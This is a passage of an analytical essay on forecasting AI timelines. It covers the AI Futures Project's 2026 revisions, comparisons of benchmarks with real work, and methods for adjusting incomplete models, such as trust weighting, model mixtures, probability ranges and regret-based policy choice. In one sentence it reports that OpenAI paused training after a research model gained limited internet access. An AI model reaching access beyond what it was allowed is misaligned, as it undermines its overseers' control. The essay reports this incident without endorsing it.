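Cotra carefully applied the same kind of reasoning as Ngo, starting from a clean measurement, asking how the messier real problem would differ, and adjusting the number in the direction that seemed obvious. The forecast would have been better without the adjustment, though still much too slow.

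Davidson's 2023 model added a factor missing from Cotra's, the help that AI gives to AI research. According to Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043, though the AI Futures Project gives Davidson's original date as 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had assumed. With the newer data, the same model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s, about another decade earlier.

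Short-term forecasts are better evidence than any of these, because people can already check them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with eighteen months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. What they expected within six months tended to happen within six to eighteen.

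Some of the misses were large. Todd had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030. It scored 94 per cent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd attributes his errors partly to caution. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he did not know whether that would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one.

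Most of these misses concern tests and revenue. Todd adds that forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment or economic growth so far. This matters because the mess Ngo had in mind may show up mainly in real work.

### Messy work and tidy work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam attributes the gap between benchmarks and OpenAI's internal records to the benchmarks' bias towards clear-cut tasks, which arises because a computer has to be able to mark the answers. Data from Google show the same pattern in messier real work, and Naam reports that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026. If the speed of AI research depends on this messier work, forecasts that extend a benchmark trend will give dates that are too early.

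Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports gaps in both directions. On software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check, AI's time horizon appears to be about 20 times longer than on METR's tests, while the author had expected it to be about four times longer. On tasks picked at random inside AI companies, it is two or three times shorter than on METR's tests. A system that METR credited with four hours would manage checkable tasks of about 80 hours and typical company tasks of up to two hours. The author also sees no sign that the shortfall on company tasks is growing rapidly. This is hard to reconcile with Naam, though Naam measures the shortfall against forecasts and extrapolations of METR's trend.

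METR's figure is therefore too low for some AI research and too high for the rest. Whether it makes a forecast too early or too late depends on how much of that work companies can turn into problems with checkable answers. Such problems include writing faster code for a chip, but not deciding which line of research to drop.

### The revisions of 2026

The evidence for Lifland's instinct weakened during 2026, as he and Kokotajlo moved their dates earlier again. The table gives their medians. The last two rows use the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This milestone is harder to reach than the Automated Coder, so the overall shift is larger than the dates alone suggest.

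| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the reasons for the April change. New AI models had kept to the faster trend in time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. Both changes revised existing estimates without adding anything to the forecasting model.

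The group also checked the AI 2027 story against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable quantities moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace in 2025. By July 2026 they had raised this estimate to about 75 per cent, and in August the group settled on a range of 70 to 90 per cent. In AI 2027, the step from automated coding to superintelligence takes up 2027. If events moved at a constant 90 per cent of the predicted pace from the story's publication in April 2025, that step would run from March 2027 to about May 2028. At 70 per cent, it would run from October 2027 to March 2029.

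AI has progressed at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in AI 2027, but hidden obstacles did not necessarily slow it by that much relative to what the group expected. As Todd points out, the story described the course its authors thought most likely, and their median forecast was later. Some quantities also exceeded the story's figures. In the story, the largest AI company was earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

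In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use METR's report on Anthropic to estimate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. (If overall progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI supplies 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, the result is about 1.7.) That put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although the group had earlier graded this quantity as lagging well behind the others. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 per cent chance. The group looked for what the model had got wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

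In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought that progress was more likely than not to slow down within a year or two. He attributed the faster progress since 2024 to companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. They could not keep expanding it at that rate once it took up most of their training computation. The limit he described may be real, but progress sped up anyway.

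The latest revision could also be reversed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that, because of the redactions, hardly anyone outside Anthropic and METR can judge how convincing the data are. Cotra, who now works at METR, agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi thinks the new dates are an improvement but that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below one half.

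Zvi also complains that many people were only catching up with what AI companies had been telling them for months. His complaint rests on the principle that a forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should make it now. Kokotajlo openly broke this rule in December 2025, when he left his median unchanged but wrote that private information would probably lead him to somewhat earlier dates within a few months. He did then move to earlier dates, whether because of that information or other evidence. The same principle limits Lifland's argument. If unknown factors reliably delay AI, a forecaster can adjust for them once, and later surprises should then fall on both sides of the forecast.

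The record gives little support to a general rule about which way unmodelled factors push a forecast. The makers of the 2025 simulation later judged it too early, the forecasts of 2020 and 2023 were too late, and Lifland now thinks his December 2025 adjustment was in the wrong direction. None of the long-range milestones has arrived, so these judgements are opinions that may change again.

### What the known omissions probably do

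Forecasters can say more about omissions they can name. The table sorts those that come up most often by their likely effect on when AI automates AI research and on how fast progress goes after that.

| Factor left out or simplified | Date of automated research | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage of training data | probably later | probably slower |
| Time needed to retrain models | little effect | slower |
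| AI that designs and makes chips | little effect | faster |
| Research that needs fewer chips | little effect | faster |
| Steps that must follow one another | somewhat later | slower, mainly in the fastest cases |
| Deliberate slowdown | later | unclear |
| Discoveries nobody foresees | either way | either way |

The entry for data is weaker than it looks. The AI Futures Model assumes that data improve in proportion to algorithms. Lifland notes that the truth could be better or worse than this. He guesses that modelling data properly would delay the date a little, at least if companies cannot rely fully on AI-generated data. METR found that Anthropic faced no major obstacle in the next year, including in data, but according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR had no confidence in that conclusion.

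Retraining is a clearer case, because it delays feedback in the way Li and colleagues model. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model applied better algorithms immediately, without allowing time for a training run. Including that time made its intelligence explosions somewhat slower. The delay matters a great deal if the model has software doubling every few weeks, but hardly at all while improvements take years.

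Automated chip production could make progress faster than the model predicts. It would matter little in an explosion that lasts a few months, because factories take much longer to build than software takes to write. But if software alone can't sustain the explosion, there is time for new chips to restart it. Lifland also expects companies with vast amounts of AI labour to shift towards research that depends less on experiments. For these reasons he raised the chance of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from the model's 43 per cent to 60 per cent. He still thought that correcting for unknown mistakes in the model would on balance make this stage slower, but he expected the named factors to have a larger effect. He therefore made this stage faster than the model did, although he had moved its other result later.

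Some of these factors narrow the range of outcomes more than they shift it. Retraining and other unavoidable waits slow the fastest explosions but barely affect the slow ones. Automated chip production speeds up the slow ones but comes too late to affect the fastest. Omitting these factors therefore tends to make a model's fastest forecasts too fast and its slowest forecasts too slow.

Simpler methods also leave out factors that would push their forecasts in a known direction. Lifland and colleagues extended several recent trends to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive, and got dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Extending the trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI performs gives late 2027. This date is probably too late, if the trend otherwise holds, because the method leaves out any further speed-up from that automation. Extending staff members' own estimates of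 how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. This method leaves out the same speed-up, but staff may also exaggerate, which would make the date too early. Lifland and colleagues do not know which of these two errors is larger.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Human decisions are the unmodelled factor whose direction is clearest, because forecasters have started to define their forecasts so that these decisions can only delay the outcome. Until the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its dates were predictions of what would happen or what could. Some of its forecasters assumed that no government would intervene, although the published explanation implied that they had allowed for intervention. In August they agreed to make their forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's advice to Ngo, since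 a premise that had been hidden is now part of the forecast.

By definition, a deliberate slowdown can only make the date later than such a forecast predicts. In practice, the model doesn't quite meet this definition, because its figures for chips and staff are based on what companies seem likely to buy. A government that paid for far more could exceed those figures, which could make the date earlier than forecast.

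Readers who overlook the condition that nobody slows down will mistake the dates for the forecaster's overall expectations. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance that AI will automate research in 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 30 per cent chance of a slowdown, which would cut that to 10 per cent. The overall probability is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10 = 45 per cent. The forecaster thinks automation in 2027 is more likely than not if nobody slows down, but less likely than not overall, even though their view of the technology is the same in both cases.

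One small example is that OpenAI interrupted its own training twice in 2026. Axios reported in August that the company had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes a broader pause from 20 September to 1 October, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access.

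The two pauses lasted 25 days in all and stopped only some of OpenAI's research, so they directly delayed its later work by at most 25 days. The effect on the industry could be smaller still. If a rival was going to reach a milestone ten days after OpenAI, a 25-day delay at OpenAI would postpone the first arrival by only ten days.

The changes that OpenAI made to its procedures could matter more than the lost days. A model now has to pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. A pause happens once, whereas a review lengthens every trip round the loop. In Li and colleagues' equation with a three-month delay between a discovery and its use in research, a thousandfold improvement eventually becomes a millionfold one in about 6.4 months. If a review added two weeks to each cycle, that would take about 7.4 months, and the lost time would keep accumulating.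 (The two weeks are only an illustration, since the length of the reviews will vary.)

A larger slowdown is possible. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. Zvi recounts in *AI #197* that by early December Amodei had set out what a law on pacing should contain, and OpenAI had proposed a way to measure the progress of its base models that could help with pacing. A slowdown would push the forecast later, but how much later depends on negotiations that no growth model describes.

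Kokotajlo suspects that if automated research arrives later, the explosion that follows will be extremely fast, because companies will have accumulated far more chips by then. An agreement that limited training but let companies keep buying chips could therefore delay the start of an explosion but also shorten it. If the agreement limited chips too, the explosion might not be shortened.

Lifland and colleagues hope for a slowdown, and call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If development does slow, nobody will be able to check their forecast for 2027. Suppose that companies pause for two years and automate research in 2030. The forecasters could say that they would have been right without the pause, and their critics could say that the technology was never going to be ready in 2027. Judging between them would require another model to estimate how fast research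 would have gone without the pause.

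## How to put numbers on what a model leaves out

A forecaster who thinks a model is incomplete has to decide how far to depart from its output. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, ran the group's model with his own inputs. Assuming nobody slows progress down, it gave a 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035. Halstead felt these figures were too confident and cut them to 60 and 80 per cent. The size of the cut was a judgement, and someone else with the same doubts might have taken off two points or thirty.

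### Weighting a model by trust in it

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed a formula for such corrections while studying the safety of particle accelerators. When a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. The argument may also contain a mistake. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

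P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that a catastrophe would have a one in a thousand chance if it were. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. A flaw rate of one in a thousand is, if anything, generous. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals.

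Such a small doubt would hardly affect Halstead's forecast, because 70 per cent is nowhere near zero. His ten-point cut implies a much larger one. How large depends on the fallback, meaning the probability he would give if he learned that the model was unsound. If the fallback is 30 per cent and p is his trust in the model, then

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.6

and p is 75 per cent. Halstead did not use the formula or state a fallback, so this is only one reading of his numbers. The table shows how much depends on the choice.

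| Fallback for January 2030 | Forecast if trust in the model is 75% | Trust implied by a forecast of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52.5% | 86% |
| 10% | 55% | 83% |
| 30% | 60% | 75% |
| 50% | 65% | 50% |
| 90% | 75% | impossible |

The fallback describes a world in which the model is wrong, so the model cannot supply it. The usual outside sources don't settle it either. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project cited an aggregate of prediction markets that gave a 50 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything, by 2030. It also cited a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined the milestone. Both sources concern AI more capable than an Automated Coder, so even the markets' 50 per cent may be too low for Halstead's question.

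Halstead's second figure adds a little information about the fallback. The model and the adjusted forecast both put about 20 per cent of the probability between January 2030 and January 2035, so the fallback must also put about 20 per cent there, whatever the level of trust in the model. A fallback of 30 per cent by 2030 therefore has to reach about 50 per cent by 2035. A reader who finds that implausible has a reason to question one of his two cuts.

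To estimate how far to trust an argument, Ord and colleagues divide its soundness into three parts: the background theory is adequate, the model built from it is adequate, and the calculation is correct. Lord Kelvin estimated from heat loss that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, so the yield was fifteen megatons instead of the expected four to eight. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

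The overall trust is the product of the three probabilities. If they are equal, each must be about 91 per cent for the overall trust to reach 75 per cent. The AI 2027 simulation failed on two of the three parts, because its code contained a mistake and its structure left out diminishing returns. The newer model has had more testing, but 91 per cent for each part is still a demanding standard. But a model only has to be adequate for the question. A mistake that shifts the median by a month would barely affect the estimated chance of an Automated Coder by 2030.

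That last point also exposes a weakness in the formula, which treats a model as either sound or unsound, although most mistakes make a forecast only somewhat worse. The formula works best for outcomes that a model rules out or treats as nearly certain. For instance, the ceiling on software that Davidson and Houlden assume rules out a whole year of AI progress at 30 times the recent pace. Someone who thinks that ceiling has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, and that such progress would have a 10 per cent chance of happening if it is, should put the probability at 2 per cent instead of zero. The correction can only raise the estimate in this case, because a probability can't be lower than zero. Ord and colleagues would accept that doubt about the argument can move a forecast of 70 per cent either way.

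The same reasoning shows how much trust a model should lose after a surprise. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up research as much by November 2026 as the group now estimates. Suppose that a forecaster began with 75 per cent trust in this version of the model, and would have given that speed-up a 20 per cent chance if the version was wrong. The forecaster's trust should fall to at most

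(0.75 × 0.04) / (0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.20) = 37.5 per cent.

The 20 per cent also comes from outside the model, but a forecaster who writes it down in advance cannot explain away the surprise afterwards.

### Adjusting the forecast by hand

Forecasters usually adjust a model's output directly, without working out how far they trust it. In December 2025 Kokotajlo could not tell whether his final forecast should be earlier or later than the model's. He distrusted the time-horizon trend the model relied on, and some of his other reasons favoured an earlier date while others favoured a later one, so he kept the model's median and moved some probability to both ends of the distribution. In the AI Futures Project's post he put the chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 at 9 per cent, and the chance of no AGI even by 2050 at 6 per cent. The soundness formula would produce the same pattern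 if the fallback had the same median as the model but a wider spread. Lifland moved his median later and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

Widening a forecast's tails is reasonable when we do not know which way the omitted factors push, but it is hard to check whether the tails are wide enough. Kokotajlo gave a 9 per cent chance that AGI would arrive within a period that is almost over, and in November he still did not expect automated research until 2027. If AGI does not arrive in that period, the result will favour a forecast of 2 per cent over his 9 per cent by a ratio of only 98 to 91, which is almost no evidence. It would take dozens of similar forecasts to show which number was better, and Kokotajlo will make only a few about the arrival of AGI.

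Halstead made more specific adjustments to takeoff, the time from an Automated Coder to an AI that matches the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task. He thought AI that designs and builds chips, which the model leaves out, would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. So for each simulation he drew a maximum takeoff at random from four equally likely options: two years, five years, ten years or no limit. He also worried that an idealised model might miss steps that have to happen in sequence, so he gave each simulation a 25 per cent chance of having a minimum takeoff of six months.

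Under these rules, a simulated takeoff of twenty years is equally likely to become two, five or ten years or to stay at twenty. One that lasts a month has a 25 per cent chance of becoming six months. The table shows how the rules change the model's probabilities.

| Length of takeoff | Share of the model's probability that remains |
|---|---|
| More than ten years | one quarter |
| More than five years | one half |
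| More than two years | three quarters |
| Less than six months | three quarters |

If the model gave a 30 per cent chance of a takeoff longer than five years, the rules would leave 15. Whether that counts as "quite unlikely" depends on the starting figure, and someone who took Halstead's reason at face value might have cut it further. (He then reweighted the simulations to match his adjusted dates for the Automated Coder. In the group's model late dates tend to go with slow takeoffs, so this probably moved some probability back towards the long ones.)

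This kind of adjustment changes only the outcomes that the missing factor would affect, whereas a single trust figure would mix both corrections into one fallback. But the numbers are still guesses, even when the rules are exact. Nobody has measured whether five years is the right cap, or whether hidden delays should get 25 per cent or 60. Readers can at least argue about each rule separately. They cannot do that with Halstead's ten-point cut to the January 2030 figure, because he listed reasons to expect an earlier date and reasons to expect a later one without saying how much each counted.

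### Combining several models

A forecaster can average several models instead of correcting one. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, recommends using a range of quantitative models, combining them and revising them often as new measurements arrive. The usual way to combine them is a mixture, which is a weighted average of their probabilities. If three models give an event probabilities of 80, 60 and 50 per cent, and their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the mixture gives it 68 per cent.

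In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began to mix three ways of estimating how capable an AI must be to count as an Automated Coder:

- Time horizon: extend METR's trend to a guessed target.
- Coding uplift: extend the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.
- Revenue: extend the relation between AI capabilities and the leading developer's income, then guess its income when coding is automated.

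The group gives most weight to coding uplift, because people disagree less about what level of it would count as full automation. The simplest forecast based on it uses three numbers. Kokotajlo guessed that AI currently makes engineers twice as fast, that the gain (uplift minus one) doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The gain must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19). At five months per doubling, that takes about 21 months, so the forecast date is spring 2028.

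The present uplift is hard to measure, and the result depends heavily on it. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of an estimate from METR, as roughly the smallest plausible value. The calculation gives 44 months with that starting value and 13 months with the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in April.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. He had guessed the inputs without working out what they implied, and he took the agreement as some reason to be more confident. This was reasonable, because guesses about revenue and time horizons could easily have contradicted each other. But the agreement is better evidence that his beliefs are consistent than that they are true, because he chose the inputs for all three methods, and any general over-optimism about AI could affect them all. The group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously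 chosen inputs to confirm what they already thought. They tried to choose inputs before looking at the results, but Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before he set his own uplift inputs.

The three methods also share a model. Each method sets the capability that an Automated Coder requires, then uses that model to estimate when AI will reach it. If the model overestimates how fast chip supplies will grow, all three dates will be too early. Agreement between colleagues is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kokotajlo settled on a five-month doubling time partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, whereas Anthropic's surveys by themselves had suggested about three and a half months.

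A simple calculation shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose that each method is typically wrong by two years, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two. The typical error of their average is

2 × √((1 + 2ρ)/3) years.

| Correlation between errors | Typical gap between two methods | Typical error of the average of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 years | 1.2 years |
| 0.8 | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |

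With a correlation of 0.8, the methods agree much more closely, but their average is much less accurate. A forecaster cannot tell from this agreement alone whether all three are right or share a mistake.

Ord and colleagues found a better use of several arguments in a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, where each argument covers a way the previous one might fail. Physicists first argued that any tiny black holes the collider produced would quickly decay. In case that was wrong, they argued that stable black holes would keep an electric charge, so similar ones created by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth, where they have evidently done no harm. In case that too was wrong, they showed that any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The AI Futures Project's three methods cover for one another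 only in part. A revenue forecast would still work if METR's tests were misleading, but not if the shared model of chips and research were wrong. The methods' agreement would be more informative if different people chose the inputs for each one without seeing one another's results.

Even a good mixture can be hard to use when growth compounds. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency three- to sixfold. Multiplying these gives total growth of 11 to 22 times a year. After ten years, the higher estimate is 1,024 times the lower one. Their average is about half the higher estimate and more than 500 times the lower, so it is a poor guide if the lower estimate is right. For this reason, Genewein and colleagues warn that a mean or median forecast may give decision-makers little information.

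### Outcomes that no model contains

Thompson and Smith (2019) raise a more basic objection to combining models in *Escape from model-land*. They see no clear reason why the share of simulations with some outcome should equal that outcome's real-world probability. Running a model with thousands of different inputs covers only parameter uncertainty, and adding a few other imperfect models does not cover all the equations that might be true. None of the models can produce a "Big Surprise", their term for an important event that the simulations cannot represent. Before 2008, many central banks' models contained no financial sector, so they may have been unable to produce a banking collapse.

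How to estimate what a model leaves out depends on the kind of forecast. Meteorologists issue forecasts every few hours and soon learn how often each kind fails. Thompson and Smith call such tasks weather-like. In climate-like tasks, such as forecasting the temperature in 2100, the outcome comes long after the model is out of use, so forecasters must rely on expert judgement about how the model relates to the world. Forecasting an intelligence explosion is mostly climate-like, though parts of it, such as forecasting next year's benchmark scores, are more weather-like.

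Climate scientists have shown how to publish that judgement. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reported a range containing 90 per cent of its models' results for global temperature in 2100, but its experts judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside it. They moved more than 20 percentage points of probability outside the range, although many of them had worked on the models. Thompson and Smith think this is exactly what decision-makers need, a forecast with a statement of its limits. They add that anyone who presents a model's output as a real-world probability without such a statement implicitly judges the model's structure to be perfect.

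They therefore do not go as far as titotal, who declined to offer a replacement forecast, but they do think forecasters should sometimes say that no available model is good enough for the question. Their case is strongest where a small change in an equation has large effects, as when a power law and a logarithmic equation start out alike but only one reaches infinity. Its weakness is that the two-thirds figure is itself a judgement. Climate scientists could base their judgement on well-tested physics and on how well their models reproduced the past, but forecasters of automated research have much less evidence of either kind.

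Philosophers have asked whether it makes sense to assign a probability to something nobody has thought of. Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Beyond Uncertainty* that it does. They add a "catch-all" to the list of possible outcomes to represent whatever the decision-maker suspects is missing. Their main example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policymaker might favour the plan in every situation she can describe and still reject it because she fears side effects she cannot describe. Suppose the situations on her list have a combined probability of 90 per cent and an average benefit of 10, while the catch-all has a probability of 10 per cent and a harm of 100. The plan's expected value is 9 − 10 = −1, so she should reject it.

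The catch-all does the same job as the fallback in the soundness formula, and the forecaster again has to find numbers for it. Steele and Stefánsson suggest looking at similar cases, such as earlier technologies that had effects nobody foresaw. They also propose a consistency rule, which extends the principle of making predictable revisions now so that it covers revisions prompted by ideas the forecaster has not yet had. The rule can expose an inconsistent forecast, but it doesn't help in choosing between consistent ones, since a person who gives the catch-all 5 per cent and one who gives it 40 can both satisfy it.

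### Ranges of probability

If nothing determines the fallback, a forecaster can keep every probability that seems defensible and report the range, an approach philosophers call imprecise probability. If the fallback for January 2030 could be anything from 10 to 60 per cent, and trust in Halstead's model could be anything from 50 to 90 per cent, the formula gives a range from 40 per cent (0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 10) to 69 per cent (0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 60).

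Reporting the range is more honest than reporting a single figure of 60 per cent, but the range is not always enough to decide what to do. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on a safeguard that will be useful only if an Automated Coder arrives by January 2030. If the safeguard would then prevent $5 billion of damage, it is worth buying at any probability above 20 per cent, and every value in the range is above that. If it would prevent only $2 billion, the threshold is 50 per cent, which falls within the range.

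Critics see this as a serious flaw, because the government must either buy the safeguard or not. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that decision-makers have to work with rough and contested probabilities whenever doing nothing is one of the options. It compares AI risk with the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, in which the engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials to rely on either. This argument is a good reason to make a decision, but it does not show that one number in the range is better than the others. The government could also choose by another rule, such as caution, and say so.

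Ben_West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, describes DiGiovanni's view on choosing actions for their effects on the whole future. DiGiovanni argues that people have so often discovered considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions that they should expect to discover more. In this view, expected values are therefore too imprecise to rank the options, and people should suspend judgement.

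Ben_West replies that people can estimate how much their views are still likely to change. Suppose that a person cannot predict the direction of their own future revisions. If v is the present lead of one option over another, and s is the typical size of all the revisions still to come, the chance that the lead will ever be reversed is at most

1 / (1 + v²/s²).

The same inequality applies to the government's threshold of 50 per cent. A forecaster who now says 60 per cent is 10 points above it. If later revisions will typically total 5 points, the chance of ending below 50 is at most 20 per cent, and the government can reasonably act. If they will typically total 20 points, the limit rises to 80 per cent, which is too high to be of much use. A 20-point revision is plausible, since corrections to the AI 2027 model lowered one of its headline probabilities by 25 points within a year.

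The weak point is the estimate of s. Ben_West compares the method to a chess program, which thinks for longer if its preferred move keeps changing. A reader objected that chess programs have learned from huge numbers of games that resemble the next one, while the future may not resemble the past. Ben_West accepted that the estimate depends on the future resembling the past. The argument also assumes that people think of the most important considerations first, at least by their own standards, and it covers only conclusions they could draw from facts they already have. In 2008, for example, Yudkowsky and Hanson could not have foreseen deep learning's success by thinking for longer.

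Steele and Stefánsson take a middle position. They allow people to use ranges but would find it very surprising if unknown possibilities required them to.

### Choosing policies that do well across models

A government can also look for a policy that does tolerably well whichever model is right, without using probabilities. One common rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between what a policy achieves and what the best policy would have achieved in the same circumstances. The scores below are invented to show how the rule works.

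| Policy | Explosion | Steady acceleration | Stall | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict limits on AI research now | 80 | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Build the means to pause later | 60 | 70 | 60 | 30 |
| Wait | 0 | 60 | 90 | 80 |

Strict limits are the best policy if there is an explosion, and waiting is best if progress stalls. Building the means to pause is never more than 30 points behind the best policy, so the rule selects it without the government having to estimate how likely an explosion is.

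The government still had to decide that an explosion belonged in the table. If it leaves out that column, the largest regret from waiting falls to 10, and waiting becomes the recommended policy. Adding a far-fetched scenario with extreme scores could change the recommendation again. The method therefore still involves a crude judgment of probability, because the government treats each scenario as either worth considering or not. The recommendation also depends on the scores, and for some decisions no option may do well in every scenario, as the defender of AI 2027 argued about policy work.

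Scenario planning is a more careful way to draw up the list. As Steele and Stefánsson describe it, planners pick the few factors that most affect the outcome and combine their extreme values. For AI, the factors might be the strength of the feedback loop, the supply of chips and whether governments intervene. Where a detailed model exists, a computer can generate up to millions of scenarios and group them into a few that people can understand. Steele and Stefánsson see this as an attempt to cover the possibilities so widely that later surprises only fill in details. The attempt can still fail if a surprise involves a factor nobody chose.

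### What a forecaster would have to publish

Every method needs some numbers that no model supplies. Outsiders can examine those numbers only if the forecaster publishes them.

| Method | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Weighting by trust | The model's own probability, the trust placed in it, and the fallback for the same date with its source |
| Adjusting by hand | The forecast before and after, with a separate size and reason for each adjustment |
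| Combining models | Each model's result and weight, the parts they share, who chose the inputs, and whether they had seen the results |
| Stating a model's limits | The chance that the truth lies outside the model's range, and the questions for which the model is unsuitable |
| Giving a range | The lowest and highest values, and the assumptions that produce each |
| Choosing a robust policy | The scenarios, the score of each policy in each one, and the reasons for leaving other scenarios out |

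The AI Futures Project already publishes much of this. It shows the model's results beside each forecaster's own view and disclosed that Lifland had seen some results early. Halstead's two sets of figures let a reader work out how much trust in the model they imply for any given fallback. If he also published his fallback for January 2030, the probability he would give without the model, a critic who preferred 40 per cent to his 60 could tell whether they disagreed about the model or about everything else.
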